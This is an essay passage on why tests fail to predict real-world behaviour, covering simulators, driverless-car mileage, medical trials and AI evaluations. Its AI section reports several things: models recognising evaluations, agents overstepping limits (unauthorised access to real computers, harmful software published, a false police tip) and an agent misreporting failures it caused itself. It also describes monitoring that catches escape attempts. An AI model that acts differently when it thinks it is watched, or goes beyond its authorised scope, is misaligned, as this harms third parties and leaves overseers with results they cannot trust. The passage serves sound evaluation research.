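Suppose a specialist is wrong 2% of the time with an hour to study a case and 20% of the time with five minutes. If mistakes by the system and the specialist are equally serious, a system that is 90% sure of its answer should hand over the case when the specialist has an hour, but answer it when the specialist has only five minutes. This comparison assumes the 90% is accurate, but in an unfamiliar case that is the figure there is least reason to trust. At worst, neither the system nor the specialist has a good basis for an answer.

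Abstention is useful only if doing nothing, or doing something mild, is reasonably safe. A car that can't identify an object ahead can slow down early, which does little harm if the object turns out to be a plastic bag. Uber's software instead delayed braking and relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road. Sending up bombers was a mild response to a doubtful warning, but missiles allow no such response.

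If a launch-on-warning system declined to confirm an attack, officers would at least know that the signal matched nothing the system had learned. They could use the remaining minutes well if they had other evidence to check, as Petrov did when he considered how few missiles the satellites had reported. Without independent evidence, they would be guessing too, and waiting for it could amount to deciding not to fire. Slowing the weapons down, as Smith suggested, would make declining less harmful because people would have time to find out whether the attack was real.

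## Testing in simulators and testing in the world

Nobody can stage a missile attack to test a warning system, so its makers usually use a simulator, a program that imitates the surroundings and feeds the system the signals it would receive from them. Smith did not think this was good enough. He argued that a simulation tests only the link between the program and the model, because the simulator is itself built from a model. He noted that people usually accept a program because it has worked for a long time in its intended setting, and he called a trial in that setting an in situ test.

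That is exactly right if the simulator and the program share one model, as in Smith's diagram. But different people often build them, and then there are two models. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, and a traffic simulator whose pedestrians crossed anywhere could have exposed this before the crash in Tempe. A simulation can therefore reveal a false assumption about the world if its builders knew something the programmers left out. A simulation would not have helped at Thule unless someone had thought to include the moon.

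### Robots that relied on the simulator's mistakes

In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey studied how this gap depends on the random noise in a robot's sensors and motors. They based their simulator on careful measurements of a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across.

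They did not write the control programs themselves. A computer started with random ones, scored them in the simulator, and repeatedly combined and altered the better ones. The researchers ran this search five times for each of two tasks at each of three noise levels. They then loaded the resulting programs into the real robot and gave marks out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

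| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These averages are weak evidence, since each covers only five programs and the researchers assigned the scores themselves. The individual failures are more informative. One program that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees whenever it met a wall, so it circled the simulated arena forever. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side whose sensors the program ignored.

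Too much noise in the simulator caused a different problem. With one of the lamp-seeking programs, the two light readings were just too low to drive the robot forwards when it faced the lamp squarely. In the simulator, random jumps kept pushing the readings over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and made little progress.

Each simulator had one quantity wrong, and the search found a program that depended on the error. Developing a program in a simulator is therefore riskier than testing a finished one there. A search that keeps the best of a thousand candidates will tend to favour those that score higher because of the simulator's errors.

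### Many wrong simulators

If nobody can build an exact simulator, it may help to build many that are wrong in different ways, a method called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate an object on a table from one camera picture. All the training pictures were simulated, and none looked real. The simulator covered the table, the robot and every object in random colours, gradients and checks, and varied the lights, the camera's position and the clutter.

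The network was off by an average of about 1.5 centimetres on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Varying the simulated pictures works because the network can't rely on anything that keeps changing. If a cube is blue in one picture and chequered in the next, its colour doesn't help the network find it, but its shape and size are the same in every picture and on the real table. The simulator's designers deliberately break spurious correlations this way, but only those involving features they choose to vary. When the researchers left clutter out of the training pictures, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 centimetres to 7.2. Accuracy also fell considerably when they used fewer than 1,000 textures.

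The same method can be used for movement. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck 10 centimetres across a table. The puck travels

distance = speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8)

in metres, so if the friction is 0.5, a push that starts it at 1 metre a second is about right. A program trained only on that table can learn this one push, but on a real table with a friction of 0.4 the puck slides nearly 13 centimetres. If the simulated tables range from 0.3 to 0.7, no single push works on all of them, and the program has to learn to check where the puck stopped and correct its position. It could then manage on the real table even if no simulated one had a friction of exactly 0.4.

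In the Zave–Jackson formula, randomizing the simulator makes W a weaker assumption, because the friction only has to lie within a range. Engineers have to choose that range. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains, they usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that the variations cover the machine's behavior. They also have to choose what to vary. If simulated pucks can only slide, the program's training won't include one that tips over.

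### Simulators learned from video

Many robotics researchers now use learned simulators, which they call "world models". A network trained on video takes the current image and the robot's next movement, and generates the next image. Researchers don't have to enter the friction of a table or the shape of every object on it.

To test such a simulator, researchers run the same control programs in it and in the world. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses agreement between the two sets of results as its main measure. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with eight versions of a program for a two-armed robot and more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. It also predicted how much various changes would harm the best version, with extra toys on the table having the least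 effect, a new background having more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up having the most.

Others have since reported even closer agreement. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between eight control programs' scores in the simulator and their scores on a real-world leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six programs over 540 evaluations, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88.

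A correlation near 1 doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are right. If four programs succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in the world and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in the simulator, the correlation is 1, even though every simulated rate is half the real one. The Google simulator's success rates were too low. Those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both simulators it tested made tasks easier than they are in the world. Because the errors go in both directions, there is no standard correction. As on the rebuilt ImageNet, the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

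The value of a test also depends on what researchers compare the simulator with. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other learned simulators sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. *PrimeSim* (2026) found that one learned simulator underrated the three best programs by 12 to 18 percentage points. But both papers used a conventional simulator as the standard, so good agreement shows only that two simulators match. The real trials at Google do test the link between model and world that worried Smith, though only for the tasks and scenes in the trials. They also provide little evidence about programs that developers later train inside the simulator, because those programs might learn to exploit its errors, as Jakobi's did.

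A simulator can be less accurate when it is used to search for failures. Choromanski's group edited hazards into pictures of the robot's table and ran the best program in the simulator. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos, but these errors do limited harm because people can check each apparent failure. It is much harder to use a simulator to show that no failures remain.

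### How many miles are enough

Testing in the world avoids these problems, but it can take a very long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

Let F be that rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than this, they must go so far without a death that cars with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

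(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show, before the cars were released, that they were safe enough. Injury rates are easier to test because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

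The calculation relies on the i.i.d. assumption. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the calculation assumes no change in the car or in how people use it. Strictly, testing would have to start again from zero for each new version of the software.

Aircraft software would need far longer testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once every 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

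Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They found one exception, a system that rarely has to act but that testers can run quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. This is a good argument for simulation, but the inputs then have to come from a simulator or from old records, and the result holds for the world only if real inputs occur in the same proportions.

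### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo drove most of it after opening the service to the public.

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. According to its safety dashboard, its cars had avoided 47 serious crashes by March 2026, a 94% reduction. That implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference far too large to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for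 human drivers.

This is strong evidence about the places where the cars drive, but they use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 270 million miles. Waymo's cars have also been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo waiting in traffic, so the formula for a record without deaths no longer applies unless someone decides not to count these deaths.

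Waymo also uses simulation, and cites reconstructions of fatal crashes as part of its evidence for safety (Waymo, 2023). In a 2021 study, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Software that doesn't speed or drink will not start a crash that began that way, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. The test also covers only the ways people crash, and software may crash in other ways.

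A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was of this second kind. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over. Pulling over is usually the cautious response when something has gone wrong.

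Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so it would not have been surprising if earlier road tests had included none.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with a common situation, stopping for school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In the autumn of 2025, the regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove round one while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases of Waymos passing its buses illegally, and said that some happened after the company had updated the software to prevent them. Waymo recalled more than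 3,000 cars in December to correct the fault. Buses stop on every school day, so the cars must have met many of them. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, but the published safety record left them out because it counts crashes, and no child had been hit.

Each kind of test misses something, so the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules has designed an assessment method that combines several. It includes simulation, closed-track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety procedures, and monitoring of the cars after they enter service. Manufacturers who rely on simulation have to compare it with physical tests. Monitoring may be the most valuable part, because it is the only one that continues when the roads, software or passengers change.

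### A trial with 106,000 women

A better way to test a system in the world, used in medicine, is to assign people to it at random. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and then usually only one radiologist read each mammogram.

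Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next show what screening missed. Doctors diagnosed 12% fewer of these among people screened with AI, though a difference of that size could be chance.

A test on stored mammograms could have measured how well the software spots tumours, but not whether radiologists would trust it too much or ignore it. The trial included their reactions without anyone having to model them. Random assignment also made the two groups comparable, as random selection did for the shed's test pictures. But applying the result to another country, another scanner or a later version of the software requires assuming that it still holds there.

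The trial was possible because a mistake would harm one patient at a time, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and two years were enough to find most of what had gone wrong. Screening can tolerate some failures, and Smith wrote that with any program "there always has to be room for failure".

### Weapons

Missile defence gets almost no testing in real use. Smith hoped that nobody would ever test the Strategic Defense Initiative in situ, because that would take a nuclear war. The United States later built a smaller system against long-range missiles. Since 1999 it has fired interceptors at dummy warheads about 20 times, and slightly more than half of the attempts have succeeded. These tests are far better than simulations, because the rockets, the sensors and the vacuum of space are real. But the testers choose the decoys and roughly when the target will fly, so the enemy in each test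 is still a model.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a person, raise the same difficulty. The US Defense Department issued its rules for them, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised them in January 2023. The 2023 version required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers had to show through realistic tests that a weapon would work as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon that could not complete an attack as its operators intended had to break off or ask them for further instructions. Senior officials had to review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempted some human-supervised defences against sudden attack.

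These demands are sensible, and the one about breaking off is a rule for abstention. But before a war, only officers playing the opponent can supply realistic countermeasures, and a real opponent will look for something they didn't try.

War can also differ from the tests even when the enemy does nothing clever. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which could operate largely automatically, shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three people. A Defense Department advisory panel later concluded that the system's operating methods were designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to that war, in which Patriots engaged nine missiles while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With more than 4,000 allied flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny rate of misidentification was enough to kill allied crews.

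## When AI evaluations differ from real use

Companies usually look up an AI system's benchmark scores before letting it draft contracts or repair software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety evaluation is similar, but it measures how often a system does something harmful or forbidden. Both are models of deployment, because they rest on a simplified description of the work people will give the system and the conditions it will work in. In the Zave–Jackson formula, S is the test result, R is what the company wants from the system, and W is whatever must be true for the result to reliably predict how the system will behave in deployment.

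The packing shed's staff could pick test pictures at random from those the camera had taken. Nobody can do this for a new general-purpose system, because its users haven't asked their questions yet. Benchmark designers write the tasks themselves or collect them from exams and software projects, so the guarantee that comes with a random held-out test doesn't extend to real use.

### Different tasks, different winners

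The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. Hong then compared these two systems and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and no system met the standard for employees on any task.

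Each percentage is the share of items a system satisfied on the checklist Epoch would use for an employee's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an earlier round in *The Epoch Brief* for October. Six systems attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each system got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

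A tie on an index can hide a gap this large. Suppose an index gives equal weight to mathematics and software. One system scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in software, another scores 70 and 80, and both average 75. For a company whose work is nine-tenths software and one-tenth mathematics, the weighted averages are 63 and 79. Earlier versions of the two real systems differed in a similar but milder way. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trails by 164 to 167 on software.

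A company can reweight the benchmarks to suit its own work, but this only helps with kinds of work that the benchmarks include, and they tend to leave out work that is hard to grade automatically. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that systems in the October round did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI systems, it gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the systems, although its own test had caused them.

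Epoch's comparison has only 11 tasks, though, so failing two outright lowers a system's score by 18 points, and a couple of tasks could account for most of a 17-point gap. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing work that systems can already do lowers the averages. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and a different system, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first. Both results can be right, because a chip designer and a research group need different things from a system.

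### Questions from the training data

A test is contaminated when a system's training data include its questions or answers, and it then partly measures memory. The shed's staff avoided this by keeping their test pictures out of the training data. Developers of language models have trouble doing the same, because the models learn from text gathered across the web, where people copy and discuss benchmark questions.

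The cleanest way to measure the effect of having test questions in the training data is to train the same system with and without them. In 2025 Muhammed Kocyigit and colleagues did this for translation, using language models with one billion and eight billion weights. When the training data included both the test sentences and their reference translations, the larger model's score rose by up to 30 points on a 100-point scale, about 2.5 times the effect on the smaller model. Including only the sentences or only the translations generally had a smaller and less consistent effect.

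Contamination doesn't always inflate scores this much. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues found that small language models could forget test questions they had been trained on as many as 144 times, provided the training dataset was large enough. Many commercial models are trained on that much data relative to their size. But the result is less reassuring if the questions appear late in training, because little training follows them.

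Outsiders can't retrain a commercial system, so they often compare its results on an old test with those on a newer one. Epoch's researchers did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of the original, against an estimated 85% for top human players. At the sequel's hardest setting, Astra won 35% and top players about 95%. Relative to those players, Astra did better on the sequel, which people had written less about. This is decent evidence that it wasn't just repeating memorised strategies, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier and knowledge of the first game probably helps with the second.

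A benchmark can also mislead when its questions haven't leaked. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train systems for a particular benchmark, much as schools prepare pupils for an exam. New questions in the same style would not reveal this, because the system has learned the style.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model receives a test as text, and that text can differ from ordinary requests in ways the model can detect. The radar had no such clue, because the moon returned the same echo whether or not anyone was testing it.

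In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models can tell tests from real use, an ability they called evaluation awareness. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests. They scored the answers on the scale used for the pneumonia detectors, where guessing gets 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Current systems are far more capable and may do better. But the researchers asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model notices a test without being asked, or whether noticing changes its behaviour.

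Developers now check for themselves whether their systems recognise tests, and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new systems. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the full results of one set of tests, which put the system in extreme situations where it could, for example, blackmail somebody. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes the company's explanation. Haiku 4.5 had often said that the situation was a test, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised many of the other tests without saying so. The company therefore didn't trust the results to represent what the system would do in a real emergency.

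A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real but only 0.1% of those it treats as tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The evaluators will measure

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If the system treats all real use as real, its users will experience 5%.

In one sense this is ordinary distribution shift, because the inputs differ between testing and use, and the system responds to the difference. But here testing itself creates the difference, so evaluators can't remove it just by covering more topics.

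Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars' software detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this on purpose, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it.

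### Tests that reached the real world

A system may also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as an exercise. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which versions of Claude accessed real computers without authorisation during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

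In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside computers installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic accepted that explanation in July but later thought it had done so too quickly. When its researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers reran the exercise from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false belief that it was in a test is therefore, at best, part of the explanation.

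*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) covers milder cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The cases included working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form. Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

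According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the evaluators tried to prevent harm by telling Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They had not told it to leave forms alone. Their list was adequate only if every action missing from it was harmless on every page that the random selection might produce. Submitting text through a recipe site's search box is harmless, but submitting it through a police tip form can give detectives false information.

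| Evaluation | What it took for granted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security exercises built by Anthropic's partner | The exercise had no internet connection | Claude gained access to real systems in four incidents |
| Security test by the UK AI Security Institute | A system with internet access would keep to the exercise | Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs |
| Example tasks on random web pages | The list of forbidden actions covered the harmful ones | Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip |

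Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the British institute had deliberately left the connection on, as it normally did in such tests. The institute has since ended this practice. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests less like real use, since many customers want an agent that can work on live websites. Evaluators can build imitation websites instead, but a system may recognise the imitation.

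### What evaluations have predicted

Anthropic identified both biased reading of evidence and reckless persistence with the task in the 2026 incidents. Its system cards had already described milder examples of both problems from earlier tests. In a simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and then found reasons to do it. The tests had not shown how severe such misbehaviour could become. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

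It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, and two newer systems did so in about 30%. The newer systems acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real situations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar test, based on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a big improvement, but, like the filter for lunar echoes, a test built from a past failure is much better evidence about that failure than about the next one. By the same reasoning as for driverless cars, even 100 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

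Tests of ability better predict performance in real use when their tasks are close to the work itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and it has also helped to solve long-standing open problems. Fable 5.1 passed Epoch's chart-making test, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

Developers can release a system in stages and watch what happens. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first. The first users bring real tasks instead of ones the company made up, but they aren't a random sample of later users. There are also few of them, so staged release is good for finding common failures but much less good for finding rare ones. For example, if a serious failure occurs once in 10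 million uses, a first stage with a million uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a billion uses after the full release would produce about 100 cases.

Monitoring can continue after the full release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. Such a monitor works on what the system is actually doing, so it doesn't depend on guesses about future tasks, though it still needs a description of what harm looks like. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the earlier incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which relied on the systems' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they would have accepted the system's mistaken conclusion that nothing real was at stake.

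Monitoring also has to be quick. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false murder tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable".

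## Whether distribution shift is the same gap

The payroll proof, the shed's 3% error rate and the list of actions forbidden to Claude were each good enough only if something about the world was true. That suggests an argument that Smith's gap and distribution shift are the same thing:

1. A proof, a test score and a learning bound each guarantee something only if an assumption about the world is true.
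2. Nothing in the procedure that produces the guarantee checks the assumption.
3. When the system fails, the assumption is false, although the guarantee would still follow if it were true.

If this is right, the alarm at moonrise and a classifier's mistakes under new lamps are the same kind of failure. But the argument also applies to a bridge that collapses because lorries have become heavier than its engineer assumed, so it may show only that both failures belong to a very broad category. It would be more useful to know whether anyone could have stated the false assumption beforehand, and what evidence would have revealed it.

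Few authors have compared the two problems directly. *Man and Machine* (2013) uses the 1960 alarm as a warning about how AI systems handle uncertainty. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) quotes Smith in support of a general argument that every verifier needs another to check it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, discusses Fetzer's attack alongside the old question of why the future should resemble the past, but doesn't mention machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) come closest. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they argue that any system that acts in the world needs an accurate model of it. A self-driving car builds its model with machine learning, and they doubt that anyone can give strong assurance that this model is accurate.

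### What a learned system takes for granted

The i.i.d. assumption concerns only how cases are drawn, whereas the assumption at Thule was about echoes and missiles. A learner might therefore seem to have no description of the world that could be wrong.

But people make choices about content before fitting begins. The shed's staff chose a grid of grey dots and two labels, which treats an apple's colour as irrelevant and every apple as either bruised or sound. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from driving. An object classifier in a car has an implicit model of roads because its training pictures showed nothing else. Its answers depend on the camera pointing at a road, though that assumption isn't written anywhere in the program. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) goes further and describes most trained systems as running on "static models of the world"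 built from historical data.

A proof about a learned system also depends on a description of the computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a proof can cover a neural network's exact output but not the output it gives in use, because computers round their results. On a machine that rounds to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 101. To be reliable in practice, a verifier must account for the rounding rules and the order of operations on the machine that will run the network. According to the paper, no known verifier avoided the problem.

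So a learned system does rest on a description, but a test can count the errors caused by what the description leaves out. If the shed's staff overlook colour, the classifier gets some of October's apples wrong, and the test counts those errors as long as whoever labels the test set looks at the apples and not just at grey pictures. The 3% allows for everything the staff left out, provided those things keep turning up at the same rate. A proof doesn't account for errors caused by something the program's designers overlooked, but it also doesn't depend on how often anything turns up. The payroll proof covers both a four-hour shift and a twelve-hour one, regardless of which is more common.

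### Testing the assumption on new data

A proof can't establish its own assumptions. Other evidence has to support them, as Rushby notes on a page about assurance cases at the research institute SRI.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) uses an argument of Fetzer's to explain why no better tool will change this. A computer can compare only formal things. To check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, it would need a formal version of their intention, and then somebody would have to check that version. Eventually a person has to judge whether the symbols mean the right thing. The paper's example is a set of ten mathematical results that OpenAI released in August 2026 with computer-checked proofs. The statements a person would need to read made up only 0.26% of the code, but they used 218 specially written definitions, and according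 to the project's records only an AI agent had reviewed them.

Comparing data directly partly avoids this regress. The October and November pictures are already numbers, so a computer can compare them without anyone describing November. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, looked for the best way to do this with images. Comparing pictures dot by dot worked poorly, and the best method overall was to compare the classifier's answers. Suppose the shed's classifier gives each picture a confidence that the apple is bruised. For every confidence level c, we find the share of October's pictures below c and the share of today's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between them:

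D = max over c of | October's share below c − today's share below c |

Suppose 90% of October's 1,000 test pictures had a confidence below 0.3 and only 75% of today's do, so D is 0.15. If nothing had changed, there would be a one in twenty chance of D exceeding about 0.43 with ten new pictures, 0.14 with 100, and 0.06 with 1,000. So ten pictures would not be enough to detect this change, and 100 would be just enough.

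Rabanser and colleagues altered handwritten digits and small photographs, for instance by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. Their best method detected 19% of the changes when given ten pictures, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. It rarely detected faint noise, even with 10,000.

The tests also detected a shift that the researchers had not introduced. MNIST, the collection of digits, has standard training and test sets that are supposed to be alike, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was harmless, but the tests found it without anyone having to think of checking the sixes. This is an advantage over a proof, whose assumptions people usually have to check one at a time.

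Testing for shift has limits, though. A warning system can't collect 100 false attacks before deciding that something has changed. The tests also examine only the inputs, so if a customer starts to count small marks as bruises, the pictures stay the same and only new labels would reveal the change. A detected shift also might not matter. When Rabanser's group trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the other side, the test detected the difference but the classifier did just as well.

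Retraining still requires an assumption. If the shed retrains on November's apples, it relies on December's being similar. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) gives a guarantee that still holds after a shift, but only if some rule available to the learner is right both before and after.

Ordinary programs can check some of their assumptions too. The payroll program could reject an end time earlier than the start time, but it couldn't detect a clock change from the two times alone. So the kind of assumption matters more than whether a program was proved correct or learned. Either kind of program can check an assumption about what its inputs look like, but it needs further evidence to check one about what they mean, such as that strong echoes mean missiles.

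Some of that evidence can come from prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a self-driving car should constantly predict what its sensors will register next, and that a large error should trigger a slower, more careful process. This might have helped at Thule, where the moon took far longer to climb from the lower beam to the upper one than a missile would have. If the computer had predicted a second crossing within a minute or two, the failed prediction would have been a reason to doubt the alarm well before the moon reached the upper beam.

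### When nothing has shifted

A system can also fail when the i.i.d. assumption is true. The ordinary network trained on Waterbirds did badly on its worst group even when the new pictures came from the training distribution, although its high average score was accurate.

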